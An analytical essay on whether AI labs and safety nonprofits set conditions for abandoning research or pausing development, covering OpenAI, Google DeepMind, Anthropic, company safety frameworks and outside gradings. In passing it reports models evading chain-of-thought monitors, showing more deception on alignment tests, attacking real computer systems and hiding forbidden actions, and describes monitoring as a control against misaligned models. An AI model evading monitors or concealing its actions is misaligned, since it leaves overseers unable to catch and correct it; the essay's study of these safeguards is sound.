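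OpenAI has since found Astra harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, which is a setback for this bet. A good failure condition would have covered this by stating, for example, how often a model has to evade its monitors in tests before the company stops relying on them and moves its researchers to another method. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a condition, or any alignment agenda with failure conditions, since it dissolved the Superalignment team. The industry-wide limits that Pachocki later called for would hold back models until monitoring improves, but would not make OpenAI give up on chain-of-thought monitoring if monitoring never improves.

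### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind has been more explicit about what could undermine its plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Developers would first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people supervise it. For instance, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. In case that failed, developers would also limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as they would an untrusted employee.

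The plan rests on five assumptions:

- The current way of building AI, with ever more computing power, data and better algorithms, will remain dominant for the foreseeable future.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could be before 2030.
- AI may speed up AI research, and so its own progress.
- General abilities will not make large, sudden jumps unless developers suddenly put in much more computing power, data or research effort.

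If AI stopped at human level, arrived late, or failed to speed up research, the plan would be more cautious than necessary but would not fail. The plan depends more on its assumptions about the current paradigm and sudden jumps.

Shah and colleagues described two ways they could be wrong about the current paradigm. Progress could stall, which would make both the danger and much of their research less relevant. Or a different way of building AI could replace today's, in which case many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach". The second case is close to a real condition for abandoning a research plan, because it has a recognisable trigger and a consequence. But it has no date or designated decision-maker, and they say only that they would need to reconsider their approach, not that they would give it up. The trigger is also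 remote, since their examples of a new paradigm include systems that hardly learn at all and computer copies of human minds.

The assumption about sudden jumps allows Google DeepMind to test its methods as models improve, instead of preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems at once. Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They defined "too large" fairly well, as a model going in one step from being unable to do a task at all to doing it reliably. They found only a few such cases, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. Developers had increased computing power about tenfold between the models compared. Shah and colleagues did not put a number on "too frequent".

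This assumption would be hard to prove wrong. Shah and colleagues count AI's own research as part of the effort, so progress could accelerate suddenly and still be smooth relative to effort. For example, the speedup that METR measured at Anthropic would not contradict them, because METR attributed most of it to AI. Testing the assumption would require measuring how much useful research AI had contributed.

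All five assumptions are about how AI will develop, not whether Google DeepMind's own methods work. The plan does include "stress tests", in which a separate team tries to show that an assumption behind an alignment method is false. These tests could provide the measurement that most research agendas lack. But Shah and colleagues did not describe a result that would make them drop AI-assisted supervision, on which much of the plan depends.

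### The test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team did put one of its favourite methods to a practical test, and then largely stopped working on it.

Neural networks seem to store far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that represents this activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, then uses them to reconstruct the original activity as closely as it can. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each stands for one concept people can understand. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the early excitement over a feature for "God" in a tiny model with 512 neurons. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field, but on closer inspection such a feature might respond to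 any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a model against which to check the features that sparse autoencoders find. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore reasoned in March 2025 that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already help with something simpler. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request uses a kind of jailbreak absent from the detector's training data.

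The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools, which takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity using weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts but to pick up accidental patterns in them. A detector that used only a few meaningful features should have avoided those patterns and done better on new prompts.

The team ran the test on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. It used 4,046 prompts for training and, for the hardest test, 3,850 prompts from different datasets and jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to put a dangerous instruction in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words. The scores below give the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is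 guessing.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| linear probe on the model's activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| one feature | could not fit even the training prompts | below the linear probe |
| about 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| linear probe on the activity as the autoencoder rebuilt it | less than 0.003 below the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the linear probe |

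The team had predicted the opposite. The last row suggests that the result differed partly because the autoencoder discards some of the information that matters for unfamiliar prompts. Training it further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features were useful only for revealing a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed this and similar flaws before comparing the autoencoders with the linear probe. This helped the probe too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

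Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, finding that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at spotting flawed data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that their results had become "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. This support is useful but not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies.

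### What Google DeepMind dropped

The team stopped prioritizing research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders. It kept them as a tool and moved to other projects, such as studying models deliberately made deceptive. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own test was "not enough to pivot on", and that they also relied on several other groups' negative results and on known defects of the method. They stressed that they were "not committing to giving up" on sparse autoencoders, and might return if they found an especially important and tractable project or if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

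Although it was partial, this is the best-documented research abandonment at any of the organisations discussed so far. When its prediction failed, the team published the prediction along with the task, baseline and results. It had a good deal to lose, because it had earlier trained and released its own autoencoders for other researchers. Redwood's leaders had similar doubts about interpretability in 2022 but published much less of their evidence.

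Smith and colleagues aimed to beat the baseline or come close in an interestingly different way, but this was still not a full kill criterion. They described this standard in the same post as the results, and they had not named a score at which they would stop or a date for deciding. If the autoencoders had scored slightly below the baseline, the team could reasonably have continued or stopped.

In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and others wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving practical safety problems directly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that they now want to measure progress on tasks that experiments can check. This should make it easier to notice when the next method fails.

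### Objections to the test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used sparse autoencoders in his own work, thought the team had tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. If he was right, the result should lower hopes for interpretability in general, not only for autoencoders.

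Marks preferred a test in which people read the features and decide which ones a detector may use. He had used this approach to stop a model from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on the same task.

Another critic in the discussion pointed out that the team had started from a human concept, harmful intent, and looked for it inside the model. The model might use a slightly different concept. An autoencoder could describe that concept correctly and still perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The critic thought a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse a request.

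These objections are strong, and Smith and colleagues had conceded part of them, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. The team replied to Marks that its conclusion came from the whole pattern. It said that several practical uses had failed, the successes were mostly niche, and a real breakthrough should not need so much searching to find a good use. That is a reasonable basis for moving a team's effort, but it relies on the kind of overall judgement that a stated criterion is supposed to limit. The dispute also shows that people can disagree about what a precise test tested unless they agree on that before seeing the result.

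### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Anthropic called interpretability a "big, risky bet" in 2023, and its team stayed with the ambitious version for longer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into readable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

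Lindsey's reasons are mostly new needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch less. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking when they did. Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which is in tension with Leike's confidence in simple fixes eleven months earlier.

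These reasons would apply whether the older agenda was succeeding or failing, so the change is weaker evidence against it than Google DeepMind's experiments were. The change also affects Anthropic's three scenarios of 2023, because interpretability was the only method the company thought might distinguish an aligned model from one pretending to be aligned. The team still works on that problem, now by looking for misaligned thoughts that a model does not put into words. Anthropic has not yet said which findings from this monitoring would lead it to conclude that it was in the pessimistic scenario.

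## The cases compared, and how outside reviewers grade company frameworks

The table shows what each organisation put in writing, not what it later did.

| Case | Research abandonment or development pause | Trigger | Measurement | Date | Decider | Consequence | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, 2017–2019 posts | research | none | none for the private work | one review, autumn 2017 | none | none | none |
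| ARC, 2026 statements | research | a method scales worse than training | comparison of computing costs | forecast only | none | ARC is "prepared to give up" the method | none |
| Redwood, 2021 plan | research | none for stopping | people search for failures | none | none | none for failure | text the generator does not understand |
| Timaeus, 2024 update | research | none for stopping | none | mid-2024 | none | none | none |
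| LawZero, 2026 announcement | research | none for stopping | proposed experiments | none | none | none | none |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023 | research | none for stopping | whether experts are convinced | mid-2027 | partly outside experts | none | none |
| Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders, 2025 | research | loses to a simple baseline (published with the result) | scores on unfamiliar prompts | none | the team | lower priority | may return after progress |
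| Anthropic, 2023 scenarios | research failure leading to a general halt | safety techniques fail | none | none | none | warn the world; nobody builds very advanced AI | none |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | pause | scaling outruns safeguards | tests chosen in advance | at least every three months | Anthropic | pause training | extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | pause | no strong safety argument for a highly capable model | judgement, set out in Risk Reports | every three to six months | two executives; sometimes also the board and trust | delay | lead lost, or one careless rival |
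| OpenAI, 2025 framework | pause | model reaches Critical | tests and judgement | before release and at points in development | OpenAI's leadership | halt until safeguards are specified | a rival lacks comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 framework | pause | critical level reached and risk not acceptable | tests and judgement | before first release | "appropriate governance function" | no release | rivals' models count in the judgement |

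The gaps in the table depend more on what a condition is about than on whether a company or a nonprofit wrote it. All four conditions for pausing have an entry in every column. The rows for research plans are mostly empty, and OpenAI's doesn't have many more entries than the nonprofits'. Comparing nonprofits' research agendas with companies' safety frameworks therefore makes the companies look more disciplined about their research than they are.

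Some cases don't divide simply into nonprofits and companies. ARC, a nonprofit, is the only organisation in the table that said beforehand it would give up a research method. Google DeepMind, a company, published the best evidence for dropping one. Anthropic's 2023 scenarios combine the two kinds of commitment, since the failure of alignment research would lead to a halt in building models.

Written conditions also do little to predict which organisations stopped. MIRI, Redwood and Google DeepMind all gave up research without first setting a criterion for doing so. OpenAI set the clearest deadline but dissolved the team three years before that date. No organisation in the table has abandoned research because it met a condition it had set beforehand.

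A commitment can have an entry in every column of the table and still be weak. Three of the four pause conditions can be loosened depending on what a competitor does, and insiders make nearly all the decisions.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or faster AI research. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

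Google DeepMind does not promise to pause. It lists what would make a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment", and readers have to infer that it would stop if a model fell short. For a model at a critical level, there are two requirements:

- Safeguards on the model's use must bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
- The security of the model's weights must reach a recommended level, or Google DeepMind must judge it adequate for another reason.

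The first requirement does not apply to further development. For misuse risks it applies only to release outside the company, while for automated research it also covers risky internal uses, such as letting the model do AI research. So only the security requirement could stop training, and Google DeepMind can satisfy it by matching the security that others apply to similar models.

If a model reached the critical level for cyberattacks and its safeguards failed their tests, Google DeepMind could not release it widely. But it could keep training the model and using it internally if it judged the security adequate, perhaps because a rival's security was no better.

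The condition for release is firmer. Google DeepMind may release a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For misuse, it may take marginal risk into account. OpenAI must announce publicly when it uses its exception for rivals, but Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one ordinary consideration and does not commit to any announcement.

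It also doesn't name the governance function. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin.

Some of the wording did become stricter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the previous version as introducing its requirements with "if, for example", and version 3.1 drops "for example". Google DeepMind has also turned its exploratory treatment of misalignment into a process. Once a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that it might seriously undermine human control, the company will assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if necessary. For its most advanced threshold, the full automation of AI research teams, Google DeepMind recommends security at level 4 on RAND's scale but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic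 takes the same position on its own industry recommendations.

### Three reviews of many companies

METR compared the 12 company policies that existed in December 2025. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Six had both, and only Cohere's had neither. METR recorded whether a policy contained such a condition but did not grade its strength. Microsoft's statement that "we will pause development and deployment" if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk counts the same as NVIDIA's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

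Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored the companies from 0 to 100 percent on each. On the criterion of having a clear policy of pausing development if safeguards fall short, four companies scored 50 percent and the other eight scored 25 percent or less.

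The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on much more than their safety frameworks. Seven experts gave letter grades in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index has no separate grade for halting, so the table below gives the grade for safety frameworks.

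| Company | Halting conditions found by METR | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues | Their score for halting | Frameworks grade from Future of Life Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | deployment and development | 34% | 50% | B- |
| OpenAI | deployment and development | 33% | 50% | C+ |
| G42 | deployment and development | 24% | 25% or less | not graded |
| Meta | deployment and development | 21% | 50% | C- |
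| Google DeepMind | deployment and development | 20% | 25% or less | C |
| Microsoft | deployment and development | 18% | 25% or less | not graded |
| Amazon | deployment | 18% | 25% or less | not graded |
| xAI | deployment | 16% | 50% | D |
| NVIDIA | development | 16% | 25% or less | not graded |
| Magic | development | 11% | 25% or less | not graded |
| Naver | deployment | 10% | 25% or less | not graded |
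| Cohere | neither | 8% | 25% or less | not graded |

The four companies with the best scores for halting all made qualified promises. OpenAI did not address withdrawing a model it had already released. Anthropic used weaker language about deployment than about training. Meta would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, a condition that depends on what other tools can already do. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

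Oddly, xAI's "may" scored at least twice as high as Microsoft's "will". The scores reflect detail as well as firmness, which might explain the difference. Still, they could easily mislead someone trying to find out which company had promised to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's grades have a similar problem. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B-, even though the company had dropped its general pause commitment in between. Anthropic's new Risk Reports may have outweighed the loss, but outsiders can't tell because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

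### What the gradings leave out

Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the frameworks, not whether companies followed them. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although the company had promised in its framework to share results. They also acknowledge that their method can't detect a threshold set too high to be useful, and that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite, so its 50 percent score for halting applies to a commitment that no longer exists.

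The Future of Life Institute looked at more evidence, but most of it was information that companies had chosen to publish. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and answering was one of the indicators. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which partly tests agreement with a political position. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's training holds. Mistral, which came last and lets users download its models, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

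The two gradings aren't fully independent, because the index took its safety framework indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI. Low grades from both are therefore weaker evidence of poor frameworks than low grades from two independent reviews would be.

Nobody seems to have graded nonprofits' research agendas in the same way, so nonprofits can leave out failure conditions without being publicly marked down. Arb Research's annual review describes the assumptions behind many agendas but does not score their conditions for stopping. Companies are easier to grade because the 2024 AI summit in Seoul produced a common set of commitments to publish frameworks, whereas research agendas have no common form. A grader could still check agendas for the six elements, and most of the nonprofits above would score close to zero.

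### Are the conditions too vague?

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies and found that eight scored 10 percent or less for numerical risk thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept.

The best argument against setting precise conditions is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well, so any number would be arbitrary. Some companies have nevertheless published precise conditions, though these are not always demanding. METR quotes xAI's rule that a model may be deployed only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test called MASK, so a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass.

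Even under the stricter rule, chance can affect whether a model passes. If xAI asked 200 restricted questions, a model that answered 9 would pass and one that answered 11 would fail, but a model with a true rate of exactly 5 percent could easily produce either result. xAI could allow for this by accepting at most 4 answers out of 200, because a model with a true rate of 5 percent would have less than a 3 percent chance of answering so few. That would not address the larger worry that the questions may be a poor guide to real weapons work.

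Magic, a small developer, found a useful way around that worry. It promised to halt further development if its models passed 50 percent on a coding benchmark before it had tests for dangerous capabilities ready. The benchmark only sets a deadline for having those tests, so it doesn't need to measure danger itself.

Immature measurement also doesn't excuse leaving out the other elements, because a company can name the person who decides, set a review date and list its exceptions without any advance in science. The scores support this, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance, against a median of 20 percent, but only 39 percent for analysing risk. Companies could therefore fix much of the vagueness about who decides by copying one another.

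The joint pause that companies discussed in the first half of 2026 was vague in the same avoidable way. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them offered to move first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. The starting condition is hard to define, but choosing a judge mostly requires agreement.

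The complaint is therefore fair about who decides and about exceptions, but only partly fair about thresholds. It also applies to nonprofits. ARC, for example, may not know how much progress to expect in a year, but it could already say who will judge the result.

### Do companies move the conditions when they become inconvenient?

xAI is the clearest example. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them, as Stelling and colleagues report. The draft was not yet binding, but few readers would take the change for a coincidence.

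Most revisions are harder to classify. Anthropic's move away from fixed tests in 2024 followed evidence about what such tests miss. Google DeepMind's new process for misalignment also looks like a response to better understanding. By contrast, Anthropic loosened its security standard a week before the company had to meet it, and dropped its general pause commitment because the disadvantages of keeping it alone looked too great. Its redefinitions of the threshold for automated research fall in between, because the reasons were good but the company was close to reaching it.

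Timing and direction are the best clues to whether a change is suspect. A change deserves more suspicion if it loosens a rule that is about to apply. Outsiders also need a record of the reasons for each change. Anthropic publishes one, while Google DeepMind's log for version 3.1 has a line or two on each change, mostly without reasons.

Williams and Freund make the best case for letting a company change even an inconvenient rule. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but invoke its escape clause, which would tempt Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

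Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but it leaves out the option of keeping the rule and letting an independent body approve changes. They also identify a drawback. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But the retreat that the Future of Life Institute describes can't all be imitation of Anthropic, because OpenAI added its exception for rivals ten months before Anthropic's change.

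Laws may make some conditions harder for companies to change. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for legal compliance, so the law may not cover their voluntary pause conditions. The European Union's Code of Practice commits signatories to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. No company can rewrite that rule alone, although signatories define their own risk levels.

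The complaint that companies can change their conditions, and have done so under pressure, is correct, but not every revision weakens a commitment. Nonprofits have rarely faced this complaint because they have rarely set such conditions.

### Which conditions have taken effect?

At least four of these conditions have taken effect since the start of 2025, all at companies, which weakens the complaint that nobody has tested them.

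| Condition | When it took effect | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | May 2025 | safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not hold back the model |
| OpenAI's requirements for Critical models | August 2026 | some training stopped for weeks; release followed with restrictions |
| OpenAI's rule for serious alerts during training | September 2026, if the alert was of the highest priority | staff stopped the run about two hours late; a wider pause followed |
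| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | November 2026 | extra security and monitoring, but no required pause |

These conditions led to safeguards and short delays. None has yet forced a company to hold back a valuable model for many months.

Some of the most visible restrictions of 2026 came from Anthropic's own judgement and a government order, apparently not from the company's written thresholds. In April Anthropic gave its new model Mythos to only a few trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, NDTV reports. Yet Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had removed all references to cyber operations from its policy in February. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

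Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a good condition may never need to cause a pause. If a company knows that it will have to pause without safeguards, it should build them early, as Anthropic did in 2025. An outsider who sees no pause can't tell whether the condition worked this way or was too weak to matter. The useful evidence is what the company did beforehand, such as spending money on safeguards or changing its schedule, and by that standard Anthropic's safeguard rule worked.

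The complaint still holds almost completely for research. MIRI's admission and Google DeepMind's experiments tested the organisations' honesty, but not a condition they had set in advance. The next chance to test such a condition comes in 2027, when ARC's forecast period ends.

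## Whether funding, products and reputation explain the differences

Organisations may have weak or missing kill criteria because they avoid promises that would be painful to keep. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, wrote that the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew (2026) reports. Defenders of the companies use the same idea. Karnofsky's argument that burdensome rules distort risk assessments assumes that staff respond to the burden a result would impose. The explanation can be tested. If it is right, the more an organisation would lose by stopping, the vaguer its condition for stopping will be.

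Cost alone does not explain the differences, since MIRI had far less money at stake than Anthropic but did not write a more precise condition. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, while MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million in all of 2025. Anthropic's pause conditions cover all six elements, and MIRI wrote no condition.

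That comparison mixes research abandonment with development pauses, so it isn't a fair test by itself. But the claim also fits the evidence poorly when the kind of stop is the same. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's research plans had almost as few conditions for abandonment as the nonprofits' plans. If the claim were right, the companies' conditions would have been firmer, because a company can close a research project without endangering itself. Small developers would also have written firmer pause conditions than large ones, because they have less revenue to lose. Magic did write an unusually precise condition, but METR found no halting condition in the policy of Cohere, another small developer.

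The claim that funding, products and reputation explain the differences is best supported within a single company. Anthropic's firm commitments since February 2026 are mostly the less demanding ones. Williams and Freund call them relatively modest, citing the commitment to keep the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already had. The more demanding measures are now only recommendations for the whole industry.

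### What donors and investors reward

For nonprofits, the funding explanation works only if donors punish them for admitting failure, and there is little evidence on whether donors do. MIRI's largest gift arrived five months after its admission, but from a donor who already knew MIRI. The clearest statement from a funder comes from Coefficient Giving, which treats evidence of why alignment is hard as an acceptable outcome of its grant to Resolution. That should make it easier for Resolution to abandon a failing approach, because Simonson and Staw found in experiments that people gave up failing projects more readily when a bad outcome threatened them less.

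Neither Resolution nor MIRI has written kill criteria, though both are now well funded. This suggests that fear of losing money isn't what stops nonprofits from writing them, since groups with ample funds and tolerant donors have less to fear. A simpler possibility is that funders don't ask for them. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI general support, and Canada and Germany committed money to LawZero before it had validated its method. A funder could easily change this by asking each grantee, at renewal, for one page on what would make it abandon its approach.

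Investors in Anthropic have more at stake but little formal power. The company filed publicly in October 2026 to sell shares, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that public shareholders will have no say in how it is run. Mowshowitz writes that a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Shareholders who opposed a pause therefore couldn't outvote founders who wanted one. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the decision would rest largely with people who own a good deal of the company.

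Anthropic could also afford a pause of some months, which would threaten its growth and share price long before its survival. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that it owes around $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so Anthropic could have made those payments for two to three years with no revenue, leaving aside its other costs.

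*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, points out that Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because Anthropic has raised money so often that a policy change at almost any time would have fallen near a funding round.

### Products and competition

Anthropic's filings describe what a pause would cost it. New models drive its revenue, and Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote the company as saying that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic released nothing for six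 months, it would have no such models to sell. Its customers wouldn't all leave at once, but freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a six-month pause could let them catch up.

Anthropic also acknowledged in its filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The filing therefore shows that the competitive disadvantage is real, but not that it determined the wording of any policy.

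In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models developed too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company now presents this situation to investors as a business risk that could lead to accidents, regulation and reputational harm.

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 counts against the strongest form of the product explanation. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after the model did poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. OpenAI gave up a flagship product while competing with other companies, but it released a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so it still had a new product to sell.

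The effect of competition is clearest in the exceptions. Three of the four pause conditions can become looser because of what a rival does, while none of the research plans has such an exception. Product pressure therefore seems to explain the exceptions to pause conditions better than it explains why companies adopt the conditions.

### The embarrassment of a broken promise

It is easy to notice when a company breaks a precise promise. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The company later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the original promise also covered tests for warning signs. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up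 copy of the policy but had not pointed it out in the main version history.

A reporter could not have written that article about a promise to "strongly consider" something. An organisation might conclude from this that it is safer not to bind itself to precise targets. Anthropic's later policy fits that conclusion, since its most precise targets are now the non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

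Companies also keep voluntary promises largely because breaking them would be embarrassing. Williams and Freund argue that the old pause commitment made it riskier for a company's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that such a release could have led to public scrutiny or even regulation. They doubt that a company would face the same reaction if it acknowledged in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptable and still defended the release. So a company that softens a promise to avoid embarrassment also removes one of the main reasons to expect it to behave well.

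In research, admitting failure is less embarrassing if nobody can point to an earlier promise. Groups concerned about their reputation would therefore admit failures openly but not say in advance what would make them abandon an approach, which is roughly what MIRI, Redwood and Google DeepMind did. But researchers who couldn't foresee what failure would look like would do the same. If a group had written such conditions privately and kept them out of its public plans, that would favour the reputational explanation, though outsiders can't see whether any group did.

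### Whether research is simply easier to test

An alternative explanation is that claims about research are easier to test than claims about catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind could compare sparse autoencoders with a simpler tool on the same prompts, but developers cannot repeatedly release a dangerous model to measure how often it causes a disaster.

If testability explained who writes conditions for abandoning an approach, research plans would have the more precise conditions, but they have fewer of them. Testability better explains the differences between research groups. ARC could state a condition for giving up a method because the computation it needs is measurable, while MIRI was trying to become less confused, which is much harder to measure. But Redwood set no stopping condition for its story filter, even though the filter was easy to measure.

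### Whether stopping alone would help

Anthropic's own explanation is that one company's pause may not make the world safer if others continue. If that explanation is correct, a company will commit firmly to steps that help regardless of what its rivals do, keep a duty to pause when it has a clear lead, and otherwise call for joint action.

Much of Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation. It kept a duty to delay when it is clearly ahead. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic proposed to pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did so too. Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's share filing to mean that it will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but wants the rest of its plan for slowing down to apply across the industry.

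This argument cannot explain why Anthropic left out some commitments that would have been easy to make. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. Having a careless rival is not a reason to avoid either commitment. Anthropic has since published a figure that could serve as a minimum. Wang and Soni report that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research in a sample week in July 2026.

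Williams and Freund also thought in March 2026 that Anthropic was campaigning for regulation less vigorously than its own reasoning implied it should. Dario Amodei's November plan, which would let outside testers block a model, partly addresses this criticism.

The cost explanation and the collective explanation mostly predict the same thing, because a pause is both most expensive and least useful when rivals are close behind. Their predictions differ when a company has a long lead, because a pause would then reduce the risk but still cost a great deal of money. So far no company with a long lead has had to decide whether to pause under a written condition.

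### What the law requires

Companies might also write vaguely because a regulator could punish them for breaking a precise promise. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does more than make large developers follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic's summary of the law lists several further duties:

- publish a report on the risk assessment before deploying a powerful new model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days
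- give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company
- protect whistleblowers.

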